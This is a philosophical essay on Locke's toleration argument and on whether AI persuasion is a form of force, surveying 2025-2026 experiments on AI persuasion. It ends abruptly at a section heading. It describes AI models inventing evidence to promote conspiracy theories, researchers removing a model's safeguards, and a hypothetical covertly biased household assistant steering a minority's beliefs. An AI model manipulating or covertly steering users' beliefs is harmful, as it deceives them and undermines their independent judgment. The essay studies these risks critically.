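
Censorship is the clearest case. Suppose a ruler bans the books of a rival church and fines anyone who prints them. A printer can choose to stop printing, so the threat works on him whatever he believes. A woman who might have read those books never sees one. Nobody has threatened her. She reads what the shops sell, weighs it as honestly as she can and assents to what looks more probable, as Locke's *Essay* says she must. She ends up sincerely believing the ruler's creed, partly because the fine deterred the printer.

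Everything Locke says about the mind is true in this case. The woman cannot believe at will, no penalty has convinced her of anything, and she has followed the evidence she had. Yet the ruler has used force to produce sincere belief. Locke's argument from belief assumes that the ruler threatens the same person whose mind he wants to change, but he can threaten someone else.

Censorship also avoids most of Locke's objections to Proast. The censor does not have to find out who has considered enough, and his law treats careless conformists and thoughtful dissenters alike, since the same books are available to all of them. The woman doesn't weigh the arguments under threat of a fine. Locke's objection that rulers with false religions can do the same thing still applies, and it is even stronger here, because a false creed gains more from the absence of replies.

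According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Proast too thought that force could keep people from hearing or reading things that would mislead them. He comes closest to saying this in his 1690 pamphlet, where he complains that toleration leaves a man free to follow "any crafty Seducer". But his official proposal was that people should bring their religion "to the Bar of Reason" and give it a fair trial, and a ruler who bans one side's books cannot claim to be holding a fair trial. Waldron's version of the objection is therefore less respectable than Proast's, and harder for Locke to answer.

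Censorship has little effect on a dissenter who already owns the forbidden books and knows their arguments by heart. It works slowly, and mainly on people who have not yet made up their minds, including children. But a ruler who cares about souls can wait, and his successors can use censorship to influence what the dissenter's grandchildren believe.

### Do penalties make enemies?

*Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015), a more recent defence of Locke in the European Journal of Political Theory, rejects Waldron's reading. It argues that Locke's case against persecution rested on the fact that persecution makes its victims distrustful and hostile, and so less likely to convert to their persecutors' religion. On this reading, the case never rested on a sharp division between the will and the understanding. Other advocates of toleration also used the point about victims' reactions.

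The *Second Letter* contains good evidence for this. Locke twice quotes in full Proast's passage on how cruelty drives away both victims and spectators, and asks why milder penalties should not do the same. Proast thought people resent severity, but Locke thinks they resent any penalty they have done nothing to deserve. He holds that staying out of a church one honestly believes to be mistaken is no fault, and writes, "Where there is no fault, there can be no moderate punishment." He adds that friendly conversations in people's homes might have won over many dissenters whom the clergy have driven away by railing at them from the pulpit.

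This seems a strained reading of the first *Letter*. Locke appeals there to "the nature of the understanding", which would make force as powerless to convince a grateful victim as a resentful one. But whatever Locke meant in 1685, resentment gives him a better argument than the one Waldron attacked, because it doesn't require that force never works. It also exposes the weakest point in Proast's position. Proast needs a penalty heavy enough to make stubborn people listen but light enough that they don't come to hate the church that imposed it, and for many people there may be no such penalty. Locke notices that what is enough to move one man "is not half enough to move the other", so a single fine for everybody will be too small for some and will infuriate others.

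English experience gives this some support. After a quarter-century of penal laws, the prisons were full of Quakers who had kept their faith, and Parliament gave up. But nobody knows how many other dissenters conformed and later came to believe. Locke himself says that careless people would come over to the national church "with any slight punishments". He regards them as worthless converts, and perhaps they were, but their children would have grown up in the parish church and learned its catechism.

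### How much Locke lost

Locke's readers disagree about what he was doing in these later letters. John William Tate, in *Liberty, toleration and equality*, his book on the whole controversy, thinks Locke abandoned the argument about rationality under pressure from Proast, but does not suppose that he had run out of arguments. Similarly, Locke accuses Proast of treating one beam as the whole strength of a house "when there are several others that would support the building". Stanton, in *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration*, gives the claim that force is ineffective only a supporting role, and Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, agrees that the argument from ineffectiveness fails and looks to sincerity instead.

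Locke spends a large part of the *Second Letter* arguing about whether force works, so "abandoned" is too strong if it means that he stopped. Let *p* be the share of people whom a policy of force brings to sincere belief in the ruler's religion, and *q* the share who would have come to believe it under toleration but whom the policy drives away. In the first *Letter* Locke treats *p* as zero, and this is the claim he gave up. If *p* is zero, a ruler who wants to save souls gains nothing by persecution, and he can know this without any information about his subjects. Once Locke grants that force can help indirectly, *p* is more than zero, and he has to show that *q* is larger than *p*.

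For fines and prisons he may well have been right about that. But it is a generalisation about how people usually react to punishment, and a ruler could reasonably hope that his own policy would be an exception. The claim that force is always useless for producing belief had failed by 1690, when Locke conceded the point, and Waldron's objection confirms that he could not have defended it successfully. The claim that force often backfires still stands. It is strongest against penalties that people can feel and blame on somebody, and much weaker against censorship, since hardly anyone resents losing a book they have never heard of.

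## Is persuasion by an AI a kind of force?

Suppose a government wants a small religious minority to adopt the official creed, and has a capable AI system to help it. It could try any of five methods:

- fine everyone who refuses to conform;
- offer people an AI advocate that argues for the creed honestly;
- offer them an AI advocate that lies or exploits their fears;
- quietly tilt the AI assistant that the whole country uses for letters, homework and recipes, so that its answers favour the creed;
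- alter people's minds directly, by a procedure that gives them no reasons.

Locke directed the argument from belief against the fine, and he explicitly allowed rulers to argue. He did not consider the other three methods. A defender of Locke might want to call them a hidden form of force, so that his claim that force cannot produce belief applies to them too.

### Coercion needs a threat

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, writers from Aquinas to Kant mostly understood coercion as force or violence, or the threat of them. Locke rarely uses the word, but he belongs to this tradition, since he defines political power as a right to make laws "with penalties of death, and consequently all less penalties".

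The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more exact account of coercion in 1969. Adapted to this example, it says the government coerces a dissenter into church if it tells her it will do something to make staying away less attractive, she believes it, and she goes partly to avoid what it threatens. A fine meets these conditions. The honest advocate does not coerce her, because it threatens nothing. It may warn her that she will go to hell, but the government would not be the one sending her there. The dishonest advocate does not threaten her either, even if it frightens her far more than a fine would.

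*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* criticises Nozick for explaining much more about the victim of coercion than about the coercer. A child with a water pistol could meet all of Nozick's requirements for a coercer. The article focuses instead on the coercer's power to do harm, which he usually has to take steps to acquire. This correction is useful because a government can still punish people while it is trying to persuade them. A dissenter who suspects that the AI advocate reports her answers to the police may agree with it out of fear, which is the hypocrisy Locke predicted. But the power to persuade is not in itself a power to harm, so if the government has no penalty in reserve, this account gives no reason to call its arguments coercion, however good they are.

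Some writers use "force" more broadly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill put "the moral coercion of public opinion" beside legal penalties, and on a broad enough usage the tilted assistant is a kind of force too. But Locke's argument does not protect the minority from the assistant on either meaning. If "force" includes the assistant, and the assistant succeeds in producing belief, then it is false that force cannot produce belief. If "force" means only penalties, the claim may well be true, but it does not apply to the assistant.

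Direct alteration is harder to classify. J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as force when something happens to a man that he does not want and cannot prevent. Officers who held a dissenter down and altered his brain would plainly be using force, even without threatening him. If the operation changed his beliefs, it would disprove Locke's claim that the understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force". But Locke had in mind penalties, which leave the victim to judge for himself, and his claim could still be true of them.

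### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion offers people "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat to their bodies. (By that standard a £5 fine is barely coercion, since so many dissenters resisted it, and Nozick's conditions suit Locke's case better.) Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes beliefs or actions in a way that people can at least in theory resist, and it includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

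They then define each kind of AI output. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to have the same effects, but by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage users' ability to decide well for themselves. Others, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, use "persuasion" only for the honest kind and contrast it with manipulation. The disagreement is only about a word, but because of it, a finding that an AI is "persuasive" does not show that it argues honestly.

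El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. Similarly, an AI arguing for a religion might give a fair account of the evidence for a miracle and then tell a dissenter that his children will be lonely at school.

Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that defines it as hidden influence. The tilted assistant fits this definition, since users who knew about the tilt could allow for it. But an advocate that tells a mother every evening that her children will burn hides nothing from her, so on this account it does not manipulate her. Nagging and guilt trips raise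 the same difficulty, because they are hard to miss and most people would still call them manipulation.

Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons, and need it to be working. This fits the tilted assistant better than the view that manipulation bypasses reason. That view suits hypnosis, or subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, but it suits the assistant badly, because every answer the assistant gives might be true and the tilt might lie only in which truths it mentions. A user might then reason faultlessly from those truths to the official creed.

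The government might object that any assistant has to mention some things before others. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, make a similar point about cafeterias, where something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. This does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

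Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leaves someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. In religion, whether someone has been manipulated then depends on which religion is true, which is the original dispute. If the dissenter really is going to hell, terror suits her situation, and an advocate that terrifies her has not tricked her. Claudia Mills avoids this problem because, on her account, a manipulator offers reasons he knows to be bad. By that test, a ruler manipulates if his advocate cites a miracle he knows was forged, even in support of a creed he sincerely holds, but not if he believes all the terrifying things his advocate says. A ban on manipulation that rulers applied to themselves would therefore restrain cynics more than zealots, and Locke thought that rulers with false religions were often sincere.

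Locke's premise about penalties such as fines also applies quite well to manipulation by pressure, including emotional blackmail. If an AI companion turns cold whenever its user misses church, the coldness, like a fine, gives her a reason to attend but no reason to think the creed true. The premise does not apply to trickery, because trickery changes what seems true to her.

A government might also manipulate people without meaning to. Suppose it tells the advocate only to win as many converts as possible, and the advocate finds by trial and error that frightened people convert faster. Philosophers dispute whether this is manipulation, since nobody intended it. Some would say manipulation needs no intention, and others would blame a designer who took too little care. The argument from belief does not depend on who is right, because in either case the dissenter has acquired a belief without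 anyone threatening her.

Direct alteration needs its own category. It offers no incentive and nobody can resist it by thinking, so it is neither coercion in Nozick's sense nor persuasion in El-Sayed's. Writers on free will do call it manipulation, but they mean the wholesale reprogramming of a mind. Most of them think this would take away the victim's free will, which few people would say about ordinary manipulation such as a guilt trip.

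### What the five methods do to Locke's premises

| Method | Kind of influence | Part of Locke's argument it touches | Effect on that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Coercion | Penalties cannot convince anyone | Applies directly, subject to Proast's objection |
| Honest advocate | Rational persuasion | Persuading is "common to him with other men" | Doubtful if only the ruler has such an advocate |
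| Dishonest advocate | Manipulation | "Only light and evidence" change opinions | False if the advocate succeeds |
| Tilted assistant | Manipulation, usually hidden | The ruler's special tool is the power to punish | He now has another special tool |
| Direct alteration | Direct modification | Outward force cannot compel belief | False if officials do it by force and it works |

God might not accept a belief that someone acquired from a dishonest advocate or through direct alteration, which also raises a question about Locke's theological premise.

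None of this refutes the narrow premise that Locke's argument needs, which is that penalties do not convince. If an AI advocate talked the whole minority into the official creed next year, it would still be true that fining them would not have convinced them. But Locke infers from the failure of force that the ruler's attempt to convert people will fail, and this follows only if the ruler has no other tool that works. If AI persuasion is such a tool, the minority can no longer rely on Locke's premise to protect them from conversion, even though it remains true.

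An AI system need not be perfect, or even dishonest, to help a ruler convert a religious minority. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was already more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. A ruler with such a system would have even less reason to fine people than Charles II had, because fines would make them resentful. Locke's argument would then be good advice about which method to choose. It might keep the minority out of prison, but it would not stop the ruler from converting all of them.

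Toleration permits some attempts at conversion, such as arguing openly against a belief, which does not suppress it. Biasing the assistant is much closer to suppression and resembles the censorship in Waldron's objection. If a private company runs the assistant, the government may have to threaten the company, and then force shapes belief indirectly, as in Waldron's case. If the government runs the assistant, it can keep arguments from people without threatening anybody.

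Stanton objects to readings of Locke on which toleration is "simply the default that follows from the failure of persecution". On those readings, toleration would no longer follow once a ruler found a method that worked. Stanton thinks Locke's theory rests on a larger claim, that people are able by nature to find out for themselves what God wants of them. That claim would give Locke a reason, separate from the argument from belief, to object to the tilted assistant.

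A better reply in Locke's defense is that he held that a ruler persuades as any other man might, not by virtue of his office, so even great success at persuasion would not show that the care of souls is the state's business. This is a fair reading of the *Letter*, but the reply depends on persuasion remaining something that any other man can do.

### How far Locke's permission goes

Taken literally, Locke's words clearly permit honest advocacy. He writes that "every man has commission to admonish, exhort, convince another of error," and later that anyone may use "as many exhortations and arguments as he pleases". He sets no limit on skill or quantity. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a similar view from bioethics, where the standard analysis has held that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason.

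But Locke justified the permission by saying that persuading is common to the ruler "with other men", so he assumed that the ruler would argue as one voice among many. The voices were never equal, since the Church of England had a pulpit in every parish. But a bishop was not necessarily better at arguing than a good dissenting minister, and someone troubled by a sermon could ask the minister for a reply. If the government alone had an AI advocate, and it argued better than any human being, the minister might have no reply to give. *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025) warns that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, argues that reserving persuasive AI for governments would concentrate power, and that authoritarian governments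 could use it to stay in office. Leaving it to the market has drawbacks too, since advertising would become much more effective.

An AI advocate is much stronger than the people it talks to, but that strength alone cannot make its persuasion objectionable. Locke says that nobody has to yield "further than he himself is persuaded" and that "Nothing is to be done imperiously", and one might think a persuader whom nobody can withstand is imperious. Philosophers commonly assume that influence is permissible only if people can easily resist it, and they usually measure this by the effort it takes to resist. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* argues that this measure has trouble with paradigm cases of rational persuasion. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number is almost impossible to resist once one has followed it, yet a teacher who presents it wrongs nobody.

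A better test is whether the argument's strength depends on the truth of its conclusion. Nobody can turn Euclid's proof around to show that there *is* a largest prime. If the government's advocate could have argued for the minority's creed with equal success, its success with the dissenter is poor evidence for the official creed, even if it never said anything false. Locke's example of the two Reynolds brothers, who converted each other and so swapped churches, shows that this can happen between honest people. The dissenter can inspect the advocate's reasons and is free to reject them, but she may not be able to find a flaw, just as a beginner can inspect every move of a grandmaster and still not see where his own play went wrong. In the *Essay*, Locke gave her one defence: she could withhold assent because somebody else might be able to answer the argument. This defence is much more useful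 if she can find that person.

Another problem is that an AI advocate present in every conversation is hard to avoid, whereas a dissenter in 1689 could walk out of a sermon or put down a pamphlet. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once one has it, but an assistant that people use for everything already has their attention. El-Sayed and colleagues add that an AI can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long period of use, change someone's views in steps too small to notice.

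If the government did this openly, announcing that the assistant would argue honestly for the creed whenever anyone used it, Locke's line about "as many exhortations and arguments as he pleases" would seem to allow it. But Locke also gives every man "the supreme and absolute authority of judging for himself". A dissenter using the assistant would be like a judge whose only clerk works for the prosecution, because the assistant would supply her facts, choose which objections she heard and summarise the replies.

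So Locke's permission should extend to a very strong honest persuader only where people can decline to listen and can get an equally capable answer from someone else. A government could meet both conditions by giving the minority's ministers the same AI system and leaving the household assistant alone. The government would probably win fewer converts this way. But Locke thought truth would do well enough "if she were once left to shift for herself", and a ruler who believed that of his own creed would have little reason to fear the arrangement.

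## How far do conversations with AI change beliefs in experiments?

Researchers have run many experiments in the last few years to find out how persuasive AI systems are. In most of them, people rate how far they agree with a claim, discuss it by text with an AI system that argues for or against it, and then rate their agreement again. Nobody threatens them, and they can end the conversation early, so coercion can't explain any change in their ratings.

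### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and found that AI out-persuades expert humans. In the first three, each person rated one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A typical pair exchanged six rounds of messages over 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much further people's ratings moved than the control group's.

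Besides ordinary survey workers, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three groups of skilled human persuaders. The first was the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The second was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten policies and were paid for about eight hours of research. The third was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The best performers among these three groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

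| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. A shift from 40 to 53 is well short of a conversion, but some people moved much further than others. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate score for each survey worker, tournament winner and debater, and none scored higher than the average AI.

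The 43 debaters who were coached came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

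The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Coached debaters matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to a debater's message length and response time.

In the fourth experiment, each person had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. A pound is a small sum, and someone can give it away without changing any belief, but donating does take more than moving a slider.

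Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested opinions that people usually hold more firmly. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that bots arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and bots arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They could have prepared to resist, which makes the result more impressive, but they had also agreed to listen.

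### Many facts, delivered fast

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it could put more information into a conversation. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far they moved opinion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

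People's ratings of their partners support the same conclusion. When the AI had to slow down, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and it seemed more human than before. Most of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts, but this did not improve their results.

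Earlier work had found much the same. Simon describes a 2025 study in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 AI models. The models that included the most facts were the most persuasive, while tailoring the argument to each person's attitudes and background made little difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the British study a conversation was at least 40% more persuasive than a single fixed message. So it is uncertain how much interaction contributes.

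The evidence for the information mechanism is good but incomplete. The slowed AI wrote both less and more slowly, so the experiment does not show which limit made it lose its lead. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is a correlation. Even if making more claims does persuade people more, it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point a particular reader cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

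Much of this fits Locke's claim that only "light and evidence" can change opinions, because the AI changed opinions by giving people what looked like evidence. But if people were just counting claims, they did not examine the proofs, as Locke expects them to in his *Essay*.

The results fit less well with the idea that evidence leads people to the truth. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Locke compared assent to seeing an object in daylight, but some of the claims the AI presented to these people were false.

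### Can AI make people believe something false?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how far conversations with AI change belief in conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. Only those whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part, and each then talked to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

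The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's model GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all the safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects is small enough to be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced almost the same results, because it promoted the theory as instructed in 97% of conversations. After the ordinary version supplied some invented evidence, one person went from 49% to 99% sure that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft.

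Compared with people who heard the AI argue against a conspiracy theory, those who heard it argue for one also rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more. This may be because the AI was agreeing with a suspicion they already had.

Costello and colleagues did find some advantages for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, a ruler could persuade many people of something false without their passing it on, which would slow him down if he was relying on them to persuade their neighbours.

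In the third experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory but failed to, often because it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was nearly two thirds that of the unrestricted version.

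The AI did this mostly by choosing which true things to mention. In each of the first three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points. This is some evidence that a household assistant biased towards an official creed could persuade people without saying anything false, so a fact-checker who went through its answers one by one might find nothing to correct.

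The last experiment compared four newer models and allowed them all to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23, 16 and 21 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused. It argued against the theory in more than 60% of the conversations where it was supposed to support it, and average belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of use, but whoever controls the model can remove that resistance. Researchers began the first experiment by removing a model's safeguards, and a government with its own model could do the same.

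In the first experiment, a correction more than undid the AI's persuasion. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory was told afterwards that the AI might have lied, and then talked to a second AI that went through the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case *against* their theory kept their new doubts after a correcting conversation.

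These experiments give some support to Locke's confidence that truth can prevail on its own, since it did well once somebody answered the falsehoods. When only one side spoke, falsehood persuaded people about as well as truth. However, the correction came within minutes, from an AI that had read the whole conversation, and with a warning that the first AI had probably misled the participants. A dissenter under a ruler who controls the only good AI would get neither the warning nor the correction. Claims about aircraft are also easier to correct than claims about the Trinity, which no fact-checker can settle.

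### Do people argue back?

People can resist persuasion by looking for flaws in the argument, much as Locke recommends in the *Essay*. Geoff Tomaino and his co-author report in *From People to Prompts* (2026) that people do this less when they think they are talking to a machine. The researchers asked participants to discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. In fact, an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

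People who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they assumed an AI has a fixed position or no real opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who did not argue thought of fewer. When people were told that the AI could change its mind, or were asked to try to persuade it, they argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank or disappeared. The advantage also disappeared when people just read a message that they could not answer.

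Findings are mixed on whether an AI label helps change beliefs. According to Stanford (2025), people became more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which an AI reduced unfounded beliefs equally well whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human expert.

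Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite of what Tomaino would predict. Among participants who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, belief fell by about 7 points when they thought the chatbot was an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was a person. Participants saw the supposed AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. Those who thought they were talking to an AI did not clearly argue back less.

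Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI, and that this matters most on subjects that affect them personally. If that is right, their study is probably a better guide to persuasion about religion than conversations about exercise are. A government could avoid this wariness by not telling people whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people either, so their results do not depend on anyone's attitude to AI. That leaves open whether persuasion works on people who never agreed to take part in a study.

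Locke advises people to hold back when a case is unclear and see whether somebody else can answer it. The experiments also made this hard to do. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversation ended if either side was silent for four minutes, so a person could disagree but had no time to go and ask a friend.

### How long the changes last

Most experimenters measure belief right after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh and no one has answered them. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their own studies, and 2,782 from the policy experiments rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI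 nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

Other studies have found changes that faded less, though over shorter periods. About a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction remained two months later. Unlike the 2026 study, which used undecided people, this one shows that AI can shift the beliefs of people who have already taken a side. But it moved them towards a view that had better evidence and that most people around them already held.

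Alston's distinction between believing a claim and merely accepting it applies to survey answers too, since a person can move a slider to be polite or to please a researcher. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this poorly explains the small effect that lasted for months. Someone who moved the slider in October only to please a researcher would probably have gone back to their old answer by the following September, so at least some of the change was probably real belief.

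So a single conversation would not win a ruler many lasting converts to a policy, let alone a creed. But a biased household assistant could keep talking to the same people. If each conversation produced a lasting shift of two points and the shifts added up, the assistant could change a mind in a year, but if people soon stopped moving, it might achieve no more in ten years than in the first week. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, and list it as a question for future research.

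*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian project in which 770 adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that participants stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated conversations. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, as in the conspiracy experiments.

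This is mildly reassuring, but the design made resistance easier than it would be at home. Participants had cards in front of them encouraging them to demand details, offer counter-arguments and question how certain the AI was. The software also held the AI to about 100 words per message, a third of what it wrote when it beat the debaters. And participants had only four conversations, far fewer than someone who uses an assistant every day.

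### Moral and religious beliefs

Opinions about policy are a poor substitute for religious beliefs. People often hold them loosely, know little about the issues and have no reason to suffer for their views. Moral convictions are probably closer to religious beliefs, and at least two studies from 2026 suggest that AI can change those too.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One followed moral rules that nobody may break, and the other favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed them all with one of the two AIs and judged them again. People moved towards the principles of the AI they had talked to. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by nearly a standard deviation, which psychologists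 count as a large effect. Two weeks later, with no further contact, the gap was between half and three quarters of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, the shifts extended to people's views on social and political policies.

The participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts instead of working out new ones. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

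In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting an undeserving relative. A chatbot then tried to make lenient judgements stricter and strict ones more lenient. The lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and the strict ones fell from about 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later and had, if anything, grown slightly.

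This evidence is weaker because the sample was small, and only about half the participants had made any lenient judgements that the chatbot could try to change. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. Even so, the two studies make it harder to argue that AI can change only opinions that people don't much care about. They also suggest that persuasion does not always need a long list of facts, because facts alone cannot settle whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five.

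There seems to be almost no experimental evidence on religious belief itself. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) comes closest. It describes a test in which researchers told AI models that a lifelong follower of one religion now felt drawn to another, and asked for the models' thoughts. They did this for every pairing of the religions on their list. The models showed persistent asymmetries in which changes of faith they encouraged or discouraged. But the test measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone's faith changed.

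Costello and colleagues found that religious people were no easier or harder than others for an AI to persuade about conspiracy theories. This shows that being religious does not make someone resistant to AI persuasion in general, but not whether an AI could talk religious people out of their religion.

Religious beliefs may be harder for an AI to change. The AI in these experiments seems to persuade people by giving them checkable facts, and few checkable facts bear on whether God is three persons. A believer also has a congregation, a family and a weekly routine that reinforce her faith after she talks to an AI. But creeds also make many historical claims about miracles, manuscripts and the conduct of popes, and an AI could argue about those. People do change their religion, too. About 35% of American adults no longer belong to the one they grew up in.

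A ruler who wanted to save souls would need to shift beliefs by much more than 13 points, and the change would have to last until death. The English dissenters Locke defended had kept their faith through 25 years of fines and prison, while the people in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers giving their views on policies or on theories they were unsure about.

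## Does AI persuasion work on people who have not agreed to it?

In most persuasion experiments, people discuss a subject that the researchers have chosen. An assistant that people use for recipes and homework can try to persuade them only when the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such an assistant could change people's minds in ordinary use.

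### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

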